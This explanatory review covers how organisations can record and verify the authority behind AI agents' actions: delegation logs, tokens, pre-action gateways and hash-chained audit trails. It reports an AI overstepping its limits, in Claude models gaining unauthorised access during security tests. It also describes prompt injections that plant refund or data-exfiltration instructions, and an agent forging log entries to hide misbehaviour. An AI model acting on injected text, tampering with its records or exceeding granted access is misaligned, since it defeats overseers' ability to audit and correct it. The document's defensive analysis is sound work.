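In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it needs it for administrative tasks. If the agent answers, the database's log may show only a permitted query from a permitted account. To see that anything was wrong, an investigator would also have to know who asked and what that person was allowed to access.

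### Six actions and two delegations

The shop's problem is slightly different. Both managers may give the agent work, so the shop has to find out whose work the payment was for. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs and traces are not enough to determine this in general. Mishra and Sharad both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs.

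In their example, one agent works under two delegations during overlapping periods. It uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for internal documents. The log contains six actions in two traces. The last two columns each show one way of assigning the actions to delegations 1 and 2.

| No. | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by type of tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 |
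| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 |

The last column differs from the published example, in which Mishra and Sharad put the Drive actions under one delegation and everything else under the other. Trace A contains exactly the three Drive actions, so in their example grouping by tool gives the same result as grouping by trace. Putting Drive and Confluence together, since both hold documents, makes the two groupings differ.

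The two groupings fit the same log and differ only in action 4. If the Confluence page was confidential and only delegation 2 allowed the agent to read it, the agent stayed within its authority under the first grouping and exceeded it under the second.

Mishra and Sharad also give an example with five actions, each in its own trace. Grouping the actions by time produces one task, grouping them by tool produces two, and grouping them by trace produces five.

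### The proof

The proof treats a log as a function that keeps some facts about what happened and discards others:

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

E is the set of events, and R_causal records which events caused which others. The term attr stands for the details of each event, such as its actor, action, object, time and outcome. D is the set of delegations, and R_auth records which delegation each event belongs to. The log keeps the first three and discards the last two. The argument then takes four steps:

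1. Take any log with at least two events, and suppose there were two delegations.
2. Choose some of the events, but not all, and assign them to delegation 1. Assign the rest to delegation 2.
3. Make a different choice, which gives a different R_auth.
4. F discards R_auth, so both assignments produce the same log.

No method can therefore recover the true assignment from the log alone. In the example, each of the six actions could belong to either delegation, which gives 2⁶ = 64 assignments. If each delegation has at least one action, two of these are ruled out, and the remaining 62 all fit the log. With 20 actions, more than a million would fit.

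Some of these assignments may be more likely than others. An investigator may know that delegation 2 began after action 3, which rules out many of them, or may ask the people involved. But it would be circular to argue, for example, that the 480 euros must belong to the returns manager's delegation because the marketing manager allowed only 50. That assumes the agent stayed within its limits, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

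### Cause and authority

A trace links the steps of a task by cause, so it does not reliably group actions by delegation. The returns manager's delegation lasts until the end of November and may cover hundreds of complaints, each with its own trace. A single trace can also contain actions under both managers' delegations. If the 480-euro order had also arrived late, the agent might refund it for the returns manager and add 20 euros of goodwill for the marketing manager.

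Mishra and Sharad therefore describe two separate graphs. The execution graph links each event to the events that caused it. The authority graph links each delegation to any further delegations made under it. For example, the support agent might delegate payments of up to 300 euros to a second agent. Under *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, such a sub-agent has only the authority that every link in the chain allows. A payment of 480 euros by the second agent would therefore be out of scope, even though the returns manager's own limit is 500 euros.

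An investigator can tell whether an action was authorised only if the record contains the whole chain of delegation. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of agent A passing a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A began the task. The paper proposes measuring "attribution completeness", the share of actions for which the full chain can be recovered. *SARC* adds that software can lose the chain by summarising it. If an entry reads "the agent decided" to pay a refund, an investigator can't tell whether the decision was the agent's own or one that a manager delegated to it.

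Many systems already give each conversation or task a session identifier, and this might seem to solve the problem. Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why it doesn't:

- Agents running in different programs start separate sessions, so a single delegation can be split among them.
- An agent that retries a failed task may start a new session each time.
- A session identifier has no link to a parent, so it can't show that one delegation was made under another.

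The opposite error is possible too, because one conversation with a customer could include both the refund and the goodwill payment.

### How well do other methods reconstruct delegations?

Investigators can still try to infer which actions belong together. Mishra and Sharad tested three ways of doing this on artificial data with 10,000 simulated users and 100,000 agents. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel and then wrote up the results. In the second, several agents passed work to one another. In the third, an agent retried failed steps. Only 60–80% of events had trace identifiers, as might happen in a company where some tools don't support tracing.

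One method grouped events by trace. Another grouped events that happened within five seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes of each other, whichever window worked best. A combined method grouped events using traces, sessions, times, users, agents and tools, much as security teams do now.

The table shows the number of groupings each method left open and its recall, which is the share of a delegation's actions that the method found. For one delegation in 20, recall was at or below the figure in the last column.

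| Workflow | Method | Possible groupings (median) | Recall (median) | Recall (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | Trace | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Parallel reading | Time | 169 | 100% | 79% |
| Parallel reading | Combined | 1,543 | 100% | 100% |
| Several agents | Trace | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Several agents | Time | 10,856 | 100% | 100% |
| Several agents | Combined | 107,718 | 100% | 100% |
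| Retries | Trace | 1 | 4% | 3% |
| Retries | Time | 130 | 100% | 68% |
| Retries | Combined | 1,107 | 100% | 100% |

These figures follow the paper's results table, which attributes both the 10,856 groupings and the 79% recall to the time method. The paper's text instead attributes the groupings to the trace method and the recall to the combined method.

Grouping by trace left only one possibility, but in two of the workflows it missed almost all of a delegation's actions, because a typical delegation was spread over 35 or 55 separate pieces of the execution graph. Traces worked much better with several agents, because each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of their set-up, but it suggests that a company with simple tasks and thorough tracing could have less trouble.

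Perfect recall alone doesn't show that the combined method is useful, because a method that put every event in the log into one group would also find all of a delegation's actions, along with everyone else's. Mishra and Sharad don't report precision, the share of a group that belongs to the delegation, so it is hard to tell how much unrelated activity an investigator would have to sort through. Because they chose the conditions to expose failures, their results are good evidence that these methods can fail badly, but weak evidence of how often they do so in real companies.

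### The cost of recording delegations

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the agent acts. A gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, would add a delegation identifier to the record of every tool call it handles. In the experiment, this system left only one possible grouping and had a recall of 100%, but both results were guaranteed because the gateway also supplied the correct answers for the test. The results apply only to calls the gateway handled, and its coverage was set at 80% in the artificial data. Other calls would have no delegation identifier.

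The overhead is a more informative result. In a small test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the extra data increased the average record by 72%, from 341 to 588 bytes, which adds about 247 megabytes per million events. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, too little for a customer to notice. Mishra and Sharad expect this overhead to rise in larger systems.

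The identifiers also made searches simpler. By the researchers' own count, finding what an agent had done under a delegation took six to 14 matching and joining operations with ordinary logs, depending on the question, and one to three with the new records.

A delegation identifier shows only which delegation an action ran under. The proposed record has no standard field for payment amounts or delegation limits, so it could link the refund to the returns manager without showing that 480 euros was below the limit of 500.

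Scope is even harder to check when the user delegates a task in an ordinary sentence. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks an agent to "Summarize our Q4 sales performance." The agent reads the sales data, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. Software could flag the pay table as a new and more sensitive kind of data for this delegation. But a person would have to decide whether the request covered it, and people might disagree about whether it covered searching the customer records.

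The system also can't establish whether the person who delegated authority intended a particular action. If a prompt injection causes a refund, the record will correctly attribute it to the returns manager's delegation, even though the manager never wanted the refund.

### Does the proof only assume a missing field?

The proof may seem circular, since its premise is that the log doesn't record delegations and its conclusion is that nobody can recover them from the log. The same argument would apply to anything else a log leaves out, such as the colour of the headphones, and adding the missing field would solve the problem.

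This is right about the mathematics. The result matters because of a separate, factual claim that common logs leave delegations out. NIST's list of what a log entry must contain doesn't include the authority for an action, and OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation identifier but doesn't define one. The claim isn't true of every system. If the shop gave its agent a separate payment account for each manager, the account name in the log would identify the delegation, and the proof wouldn't apply.

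Mishra and Sharad reply that a field alone is not enough, because its contents need rules. The rules must control who issues the identifiers, because a compromised agent that could write any identifier could label a fraudulent payment with the returns manager's delegation. They must also cover inheritance, so that a search for that delegation finds the payments made by a second agent.

A blank delegation field could mean that no delegation covered the payment, which might be a serious breach, or that the software failed to record one, which might be a technical fault. Mishra and Sharad therefore want the gateway to mark a missing delegation as unknown.

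These are good reasons to think that a useful delegation record needs more than one new field. They show why the obvious repair could fail, but the proof still depends just as much on its assumption. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) cite the same gap as a reason to pass both delegation identifiers and their parent links along with an agent's work. They propose an architecture but don't test how well this works.

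### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions?

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 28% of survey respondents could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure.

Strata, an identity-software company, describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor", which is a stronger claim than the alliance's. Under the alliance's wording, the 28% would include a respondent who could trace a refund only to the shop's complaints system, so the share who could trace it to a person may be lower.

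Strata also paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). It sells products for managing agents' identities. The 285 respondents were IT and security professionals who answered online in September and October 2025, so practice may have changed since then. They described their own organisations' abilities, which nobody tested. Some had little experience with agents, since *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that only 40% of organisations had them in production. The 28% is therefore rough evidence that the problem is common.

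In the same survey, 45% of respondents had end-to-end session tracing, but only 28% could trace actions everywhere. This gap fits Mishra and Sharad's argument that a session is the wrong unit, although some organisations with session tracing may have had it in only part of their systems.

Shared accounts can make the problem worse. Strata reports that 35% of respondents relied on shared service accounts to authenticate agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a separate survey, found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. If the shop's agent and its staff used the same payment account, the log would show which account paid the 480 euros, but not whether an agent or an employee had used it.

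## What would have to be recorded to show that an action was authorised?

To show that someone had authorised the 480-euro refund, the shop would need to record which agent made the payment, which manager had delegated the authority to make it, what limits that manager had set, whether software checked the payment against those limits, and whether the payment went through. The shop has to record the delegation at the time, because nobody can reliably work it out afterwards from an ordinary log. Several published designs cover parts of this, and the shop could combine them.

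### The agent's identity

The agent first needs an identity of its own. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) uses a method called workload identity. The platform that runs the agent checks facts the agent can't choose, such as which program is running, where, and under which account. It then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The agent presents this credential when it opens a connection, and the gateway ignores any name the agent writes in the request.

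An agent's identity credential shows only who the agent is. Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing the authority to act separately, after software has checked the user, the policy and the requested action. Otherwise, anyone who stole the identity credential could use it to pay refunds, for example.

Some systems let an agent use a person's identity. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for scientific computing in which every agent runs as the logged-in scientist, with that scientist's access token. This ties each job to an accountable person and limits the agent to what that person may do. But, as with a shared account, an auditor can't tell the agent's actions from the person's in later logs unless those logs record both identities.

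### A delegation that software can check

The returns manager's instruction also has to exist in a form that software can compare with a payment. Surapani and colleagues want a delegation to name the permitted operations, resources, recipients, period and purpose, and how many times the agent may pass it on. The manager's could look like this:

```json
{
  "delegation_id": "del-0311",
  "principal": "returns-manager",
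  "agent": "support-agent",
  "actions": ["issue_refund"],
  "purpose": "faulty_goods",
  "max_eur_per_order": 500,
  "recipient": "original_payment_method",
  "expires": "2026-11-30T23:59:59Z",
  "max_further_delegations": 1
}
```

### Token exchange and narrowing

The payment service needs evidence of this delegation. Token exchange, a published OAuth standard, can provide it. The standard lets software act on someone's behalf without their password. The agent sends the shop's authorisation server a token that represents the manager and a credential that proves the agent's own identity. The server returns a new token for the payment service, and this token can name both the manager and the agent.

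The server can give the new token less authority than the old one, but token exchange doesn't guarantee this. Macaroons, another kind of credential, have narrowing built in. The issuer starts with a secret key k and calculates a chain of codes:

s₀ = HMAC(k, credential identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 500")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 300")

HMAC is a function that combines a secret with a message to produce a short code, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The support agent holds s₁. To delegate smaller refunds to a second agent, it adds the 300-euro condition and passes on s₂ with the list of conditions. The second agent can add more conditions, but it can't remove the 300-euro limit because it can't recover s₁ from s₂. A verifier that knows k recalculates the chain and checks every condition.

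If PocketOS's token had carried a condition limiting it to web domains, Railway's software could have refused to delete the database. But the software checking a token has to be able to interpret each condition. Macaroons, which are tokens that carry such conditions, also don't record who added each one, so in newer proposals each agent signs its own step.

### Requested and granted rights

When one agent passes work to another, the record should include the rights requested as well as those granted. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example from an imagined Indian government office that handles complaints. A document attached to a complaint contains a planted instruction to pay a refund. The department's agent then requests these rights for the agent that will act on the complaint:

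| Kind of right | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Land records | Land records |
| Tools | Issue a refund, update a status | Update a status |
| Actions | Pay up to 5,000 rupees, update | Update |

The software grants only rights that the requesting agent already has. The department's agent had no right to pay refunds, so it couldn't pass that right on. The granted rights alone would look normal, so an investigator has to compare them with the request to see that something tried to obtain a payment. The record also lists the source of the instruction as "retrieved content", which points the investigator towards the attachment.

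The published code would need two changes before the shop could rely on it. It compares rights as text, so an agent holding `pay<=500` couldn't pass on the narrower right `pay<=300`. And if a request doesn't state where its instruction came from, the code records the principal, the most trusted source, when it would be safer to record "unknown".

Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate how quickly errors could build up. If each handoff has a probability ε of requesting too much authority, and nothing stops such requests, the probability of an out-of-scope action after k handoffs is

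P = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If 8% of handoffs (ε) include an excessive request for rights and none are refused, the chance that at least one is granted over eight handoffs is 48.7%. Refusing 95% of these requests reduces it to 3.2%, and a final check that stops 90% of the remaining cases reduces it to 0.3%. These inputs are assumed, not measured. The calculation also treats the handoffs as independent, but an attacker who controls the original complaint could make them dependent. In the same example, agents misinterpret the goal without requesting extra rights in about 34% of tasks, which permission checks don't prevent.

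### The check before payment

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification and software for checking tool calls. A passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, permitted actions and limits. Before a refund, the software asks:

1. Is the agent's passport active?
2. Does it cover refunds?
3. Is there a policy for refunds?
4. Has the agent's identity been verified to the level the policy requires?
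5. Do the amount, currency and reason comply with the policy?
6. Does a person have to approve the payment?

The agent may pay the 480 euros if the first five answers are yes and the last is no. A missing policy, a suspended passport or an unavailable authorisation service leads to a refusal. This is called refusing by default, but it means a fault in the authorisation service can stop every legitimate refund.

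Refusing by default can also reveal gaps in the policy. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, if the agent tries to issue store credit and no rule covers that action, the software refuses and records the attempt so that a person can write a rule. The record includes only the names of the fields, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. The person would therefore learn that the agent tried to issue store credit, but not how much.

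The location of the check also matters. Uchibeke's check runs when the agent's framework is about to call a tool, so it would miss a payment sent by another route. A check at the payment service would catch that payment but may not have a record of which complaint the agent was working on. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

They also want the check to cover where an instruction came from. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email salary data to an outsider. The software can refuse without recognising the text as an attack, because the user never delegated access to salaries or permission to send email. The shop's case is harder because its agent has permission to pay refunds, and every legitimate refund depends on something a customer wrote. A rule against payments influenced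 by customers' text would block them all, so the shop would have to separate facts in a complaint, such as the order number, from instructions in it.

### The signed decision and the outcome

The gateway then signs a record of its decision:

```json
{
  "tool_call_id": "call_8Kd2",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "delegation_id": "del-0311",
  "order_id": "A-20417",
  "amount_eur": 480,
  "policy_version": "2026-10-14",
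  "decision": "allow",
  "time": "2026-11-03T14:00:04.373Z",
  "signature": "ed25519:..."
}
```

This shows that the gateway allowed the payment, not that the payment happened. The shop needs a second entry for the payment service's response, linked by the tool-call identifier. It also needs to keep the history of each action, because an account's final state may not show every action. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used their record of executed actions to find two attacks whose effects later actions had overwritten.

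Darapaneni and colleagues combine all this in their decision–action lineage record, which has eight stages and an extra entry for each handoff between agents.

| Stage | What it could contain for the refund |
|---|---|
| Source data | The version of the order table and the legal basis for using it |
| Retrieval | The passage of the refund policy that the agent read |
| Inference | The model, its version and the version of its instructions |
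| Recommendation | The source of the instruction to pay |
| Decision | Who or what accepted the recommendation, and the result of any approval step |
| Action | The tool, permission, token and amount, and whether the shop can reverse the payment |
| Effect | The change to the order record, the person paid and any reversal |
| Feedback | The result, and anything the agent saved to its memory |

### Should the model write its own record?

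Zhang and colleagues found that the software running the agents fills in such a record more reliably than the agents themselves do. In their experiment, teams of one, four or 16 agents passed information along. The lineage was complete in 69% of cases when the agents wrote it and in every case when the software did.

The comparison used only the four groups of scenarios set aside for development. The software's lineage was also complete in all 480 later test cases, but Zhang and colleagues report no model-written lineage for those. The software's perfect score is unsurprising because it recorded facts it could observe directly, such as which message an agent had received.

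The 69% figure depends heavily on the task and instructions. In a separate study of 840 cases, model-written lineage was complete in 202 when the instructions gave only the type of each field, but in 834 when they explained what each field meant. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, are also well behind the best current ones.

In 676 of the 840 cases where the instructions included full explanations, at least one agent still misreported what an outside message claimed to permit or how much authority that message had. In another case, an agent correctly said an action was allowed, but the software rejected it because the agent had added a full stop to the object's reference. The shop should have its gateway copy the delegation identifier and order number from trusted records, and treat the agent's own account only as a comment.

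### Three designs compared

Uchibeke's design, Oswal and Cadeddu's, and Surapani and colleagues' all put the decision to allow an action in software outside the model. They differ most on delegation. Version 1.0 of Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport has no formal way to record that one agent delegated to another, and its sample passport names an agent and its limits but no manager. Oswal and Cadeddu don't treat delegation as a separate part of oversight, which they divide into discovering agents, identifying them, deciding what they may do, proving what happened, and checking what they are made of. Surapani and colleagues make delegation one of four layers, between identity and enforcement, but haven't built the architecture they propose.

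Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the software tested, provides the most test results. In a public contest, people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to transfer money. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the strictest one. But the strictest policy permitted no actions and set a limit of zero dollars, so the result shows only that the software enforced a total ban.

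Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure:

C = (1 − D)A

D is 1 if a prohibited action goes ahead, and A is 1 if a permitted action in the same scenario succeeds. A system that blocks everything scores zero because A is always zero. A useful test for the shop would likewise pair fraudulent refunds with similar legitimate ones.

The passport check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network latency. Oswal and Cadeddu have four of their five parts running in private pilots, but they say their paper is not an evaluation.

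### The seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements. They then rated three arrangements: tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking them to agents; Amazon's Bedrock Agents service; and an imagined workflow shared by two organisations.

| Requirement | Meaning for the refund | MCP | Bedrock | Two organisations |
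|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The payment leads back to the returns manager | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Software can read the manager's limits | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrowing | A second agent never gets more authority than the first | None | None | None |
| Limits on combined use | Permitted steps can't add up to a prohibited result | None | None | None |
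| Time limits | Authority ends with the task or when the manager withdraws it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Check before action | Independent software can stop the payment | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Protected records | The agent can't secretly change the evidence | Partial | Substantial | None |

These ratings come from specifications and official documentation, not tests, and some are generous. For example, Bedrock gets "substantial" for attribution because it links every call to the agent's account, even though it doesn't record the person behind the agent.

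Individual techniques do better within a narrow area. Surapani and colleagues rate credentials such as macaroons as complete for narrowing permissions, and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) as complete for blocking access to files and networks. But a sandbox can't check whether a refund complies with the manager's instructions. They rate no technique as better than partial for limits on combined use.

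### The state of standards

Surapani and colleagues checked the status of the main documents on 16 August 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, had finished specifications for token exchange and for the format of detailed authorisation requests. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's authorisation rules depend, was still a draft that its working group planned to submit for approval in December. The IETF draft that covers more of the problem than any other, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, was an individual submission that no working group had adopted.

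MCP's 28 July revision requires a token to name the server it is meant for and lets a server request more authority only when an operation needs it. These rules cover the connection between an application and a tool server, so they don't carry the manager's delegation through several agents.

NIST was at an earlier stage. Uchibeke reports that it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre lists authentication and audit trail integrity among the gaps, but the paper is not a standard.

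### From an ordinary request to a scope

All these checks need a precise delegation, but people usually give instructions in ordinary language. If the returns manager writes "Sort out this customer's complaint", the agent may infer permission to pay a refund, send a voucher or look through the customer's earlier orders. The standard for detailed requests gives software a place to store limits, but it doesn't determine which limits the manager's instruction implies.

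A language model could translate the instruction into a delegation, but the payment service would then rely on a model to set limits for a model, and text planted in the complaint might widen those limits. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from parts of a request, but note that people may disagree about how to divide the request and that a manipulated prompt could lead to requests for overly broad permissions.

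The shop could have a person confirm the translated limits before the agent starts. This suits a delegation that will cover hundreds of refunds, but for a one-off request, writing and checking the limits could take longer than doing the task.

### What permitted actions reveal or do together

Several permitted actions can add up to a prohibited one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one agent contributes "12" and another "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234, which policy forbids it to send. Software that checked each contribution separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions, while checking the contributions together let through none. Both methods let through 459 of 480 permitted actions.

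The figure of 413 of 480 (86%) is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the protected information was deliberately divided so that separate checks would miss it. When agents wrote their own messages from the pieces, a model reassembled the prohibited information in only 3 of 60 cases.

The combined check also covers only information registered in advance, such as an access code. It has no entry for a new fact that the agent infers, such as a customer's illness inferred from their orders and delivery addresses. The shop can reduce this risk by limiting which sources the agent may combine for one task, though the agent may then miss a connection it needs.

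Twenty refunds of 480 euros would each pass a 500-euro limit but together cost 9,600 euros. Uchibeke's sample passport includes a daily cap, but version 1.0 checks each call separately. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals.

### Withdrawing authority during a task

Suppose the returns manager withdraws the delegation half a second after the agent sends the refund request. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a "kill switch" before every action, so it would block the agent's next step, the email telling the customer about the payment, but the payment would still go through.

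A service that can verify credentials without contacting the issuer may keep accepting a withdrawn credential until it expires. Short-lived tokens limit this delay, but they expire at a set time rather than when the task ends. A second agent may also hold its own credential or a saved copy of the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a policy changes before an agent acts. Each method faced 240 cases, and the new policy permitted the action in half of them. Agents that used the old policy took all 120 newly prohibited actions and none of the 120 newly permitted ones. Agents that reread the policy took all 120 permitted actions and one prohibited action. Adding a strict check of the policy's version and lineage prevented that error but also blocked 37 permitted actions. For refunds, the shop may accept some wrongful refusals, since it can pay a customer later more easily than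 it can recover money.

### Authority across organisations

The payment service probably belongs to another company. It can verify that a request came from the shop without being able to verify the returns manager's delegation, and the shop can't see how the payment company's own agents divide the work. Surapani and colleagues found no documented system of this kind, so their example is hypothetical.

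The two companies would have to agree on who may vouch for an agent, how one company's limits translate into the other's, and how quickly each learns that authority has ended. They would also have to decide how much to reveal, because sharing the full chain of delegation could expose employees' names and internal rules. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that neither MCP nor the agent-to-agent protocol A2A carries the delegator's authority from one agent to the next. For now, the shop would have to arrange this transfer separately with each partner.

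### What a signature proves

A valid signature on the delegation shows that someone with access to the manager's key approved it, but not that this person was the manager or understood what the agent would do. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol in which a person's approval starts a chain and every agent signs its own step. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain later. The chain would show how authority for "refund faulty goods" reached the agent, but not whether the manager meant it to cover a customer who had dropped the headphones.

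More cryptography can't close this gap. A second signature on the exact payment, with the customer's complaint beside it, would be much better evidence of intent, and the manager would have to look at the payment.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

If a person has to approve every action, the shop gets that evidence, but the person may start approving requests without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take 33 hours. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to "mechanical approval", while too few may mean that the person is consulted only after the harm is done. The warning is plausible, but they give no measurements and call the right balance unresolved. Uchibeke's specification includes a step that refers decisions to a person, but the software doesn't implement it yet, so the contest provides no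 evidence about human approval either.

Surapani and colleagues recommend dividing actions by risk. An agent could read an order with a narrow token, but would need a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Approving every payment may still be too much work for a shop whose agent mainly pays refunds. If the shop required approval only for refunds above 200 euros, and 5% of refunds exceeded that, staff would have 50 requests a day to review, which would take under two hours. The 480-euro refund would still be reviewed, but a fraudster could avoid review by keeping every claim below 200 euros.

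The content of the request also matters, because a manager learns almost nothing from "Allow this action?" A better screen would show the amount, the order, the complaint, the limit and the source of the instruction, and let the manager approve once, change the amount or refuse. Darapaneni and colleagues add that a reviewer may unfairly take the blame for an agent's mistake unless the record shows what the reviewer could see. The shop should therefore save the screen's contents with the decision.

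It could also test for fatigue directly by adding some refund requests that the manager should refuse, with the payment tool disconnected. If the manager approves most of them, the approvals in the log are weak evidence that anyone checked the payments.

### Which version acted?

An authorisation record can name the right agent but omit which software components it had at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that identity, policy and signed records would all still work normally if someone had replaced one of those components with a compromised version. Their system for tracking components is a separate tool and isn't yet part of the check before an action.

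An agent's tools can also change without new agent code. If a supplier rewrites a tool's description, the model may start using the tool differently. If someone adds a payment tool, an agent that could only read orders may now be able to spend money. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each tool's version and a hash of its description, and reviewing the policy when either changes. Oswal and Cadeddu also keep every version of an action's definition, so that an old entry for "issue_refund" points to the definition used at the time.

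The shop should add the model's version to the decision record, although for a rented model this is only the name the provider reports.

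## Can the records be trusted, and who is able to check them?

The gateway's signed record of the 480-euro refund is good evidence only if nobody has changed the shop's log since the gateway wrote it. A signature makes it hard to alter an entry unnoticed, but someone with access to the storage could still delete the whole entry. Hash-chained logs can reveal such a deletion.

### Hash-chained logs

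In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function of the kind the shop can use to identify its model files. Here are three entries from the support agent's log. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters, whereas SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
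| 1 | Looked up order A-20417 | 0000 | 7be2 |
| 2 | Refunded 480 euros | 7be2 | c19f |
| 3 | Emailed the customer | c19f | 5d04 |

If an employee changes 480 to 80, the hash of entry 2 becomes 2a6b. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c19f, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch.

An employee who can write to the whole log can get round this by recalculating entry 3 as well, which makes the chain consistent again. The only remaining sign is that the latest hash has changed from 5d04 to, say, 93f1. The shop therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds 5d04, the altered log won't match. The auditor's copy also shows if someone has cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone can't reveal because entries 1 and 2 are still valid without entry 3.

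The hash can be used to detect only changes made after it leaves the shop. If the shop sends a hash once an hour, someone could rewrite the last hour's entries before the next hash goes out.

To check one old entry against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate every later link. Large logs often use a Merkle tree instead, in which software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that the refund is among 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the shop only has to provide that entry and 20 hashes, so the auditor doesn't have to see any other customer's data.

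Neither structure can show that an entry is true. If the agent recorded working headphones as faulty, the chain will preserve the mistake. If the gateway fails to log a payment, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry links to the last one written. To find an unlogged payment, the shop has to compare its log with an independent record. If the payment company's statement lists 1,204 refunds for November and the log has 1,203, someone needs to find the refund missing from the log.

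### Logs that an agent can write to

An agent may be able to alter its own records. If the shop's agent runs under an account that can delete logs, it could remove the evidence of a mistaken refund, either deliberately or while clearing disk space. The shop can prevent this by letting only the gateway add entries, and letting neither the gateway nor the agent change or delete them.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display an agent's work as security-critical infrastructure, and treat the agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input. For example, an agent could write "faulty" as the reason for a refund, followed by a line break and a line that looks like a manager's approval. This would look like two entries in a plain-text log, but a structured format such as JSON would keep it all inside the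 reason field.

Rein says that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. This makes investigations easier for now, but it does not justify leaving the logs unprotected from more capable agents.

### Sampling and retention

A hash chain protects only the records that an organisation keeps. If the shop keeps one trace in ten at random and a fraudster obtains five refunds, the shop has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping none of the five traces.

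The shop can instead wait until each request has finished and keep every trace that contains a payment or an error. This would preserve the trace of the 480-euro refund. But it would still lose most traces in which the agent wrongly refused a refund, because those contain neither.

A large store of records is useful only if investigators search the right part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

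Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic found the incidents of this kind in its records, though a Claude model could misread another Claude model's transcript.

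The fourth incident also shows the value of keeping records longer than seems necessary. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the January transcripts would have been gone by August.

### Privacy and deletion

Keeping records for a long time conflicts with customers' privacy. A complaint may include an address or mention an illness, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose for it requires. It also lets people have their data erased in many circumstances. But if the shop deletes an entry from the middle of a hash chain, an auditor can't easily tell lawful deletion from tampering.

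One solution is to store the complaint separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. But a hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. Someone could find the amount of a refund by hashing every amount up to 500 euros, to the cent, until one matched, which would take at most 50,000 attempts. The shop should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and store that number with the text. When the shop deletes both the text and the number, the chain remains valid and nobody can feasibly recover the complaint from the hash.

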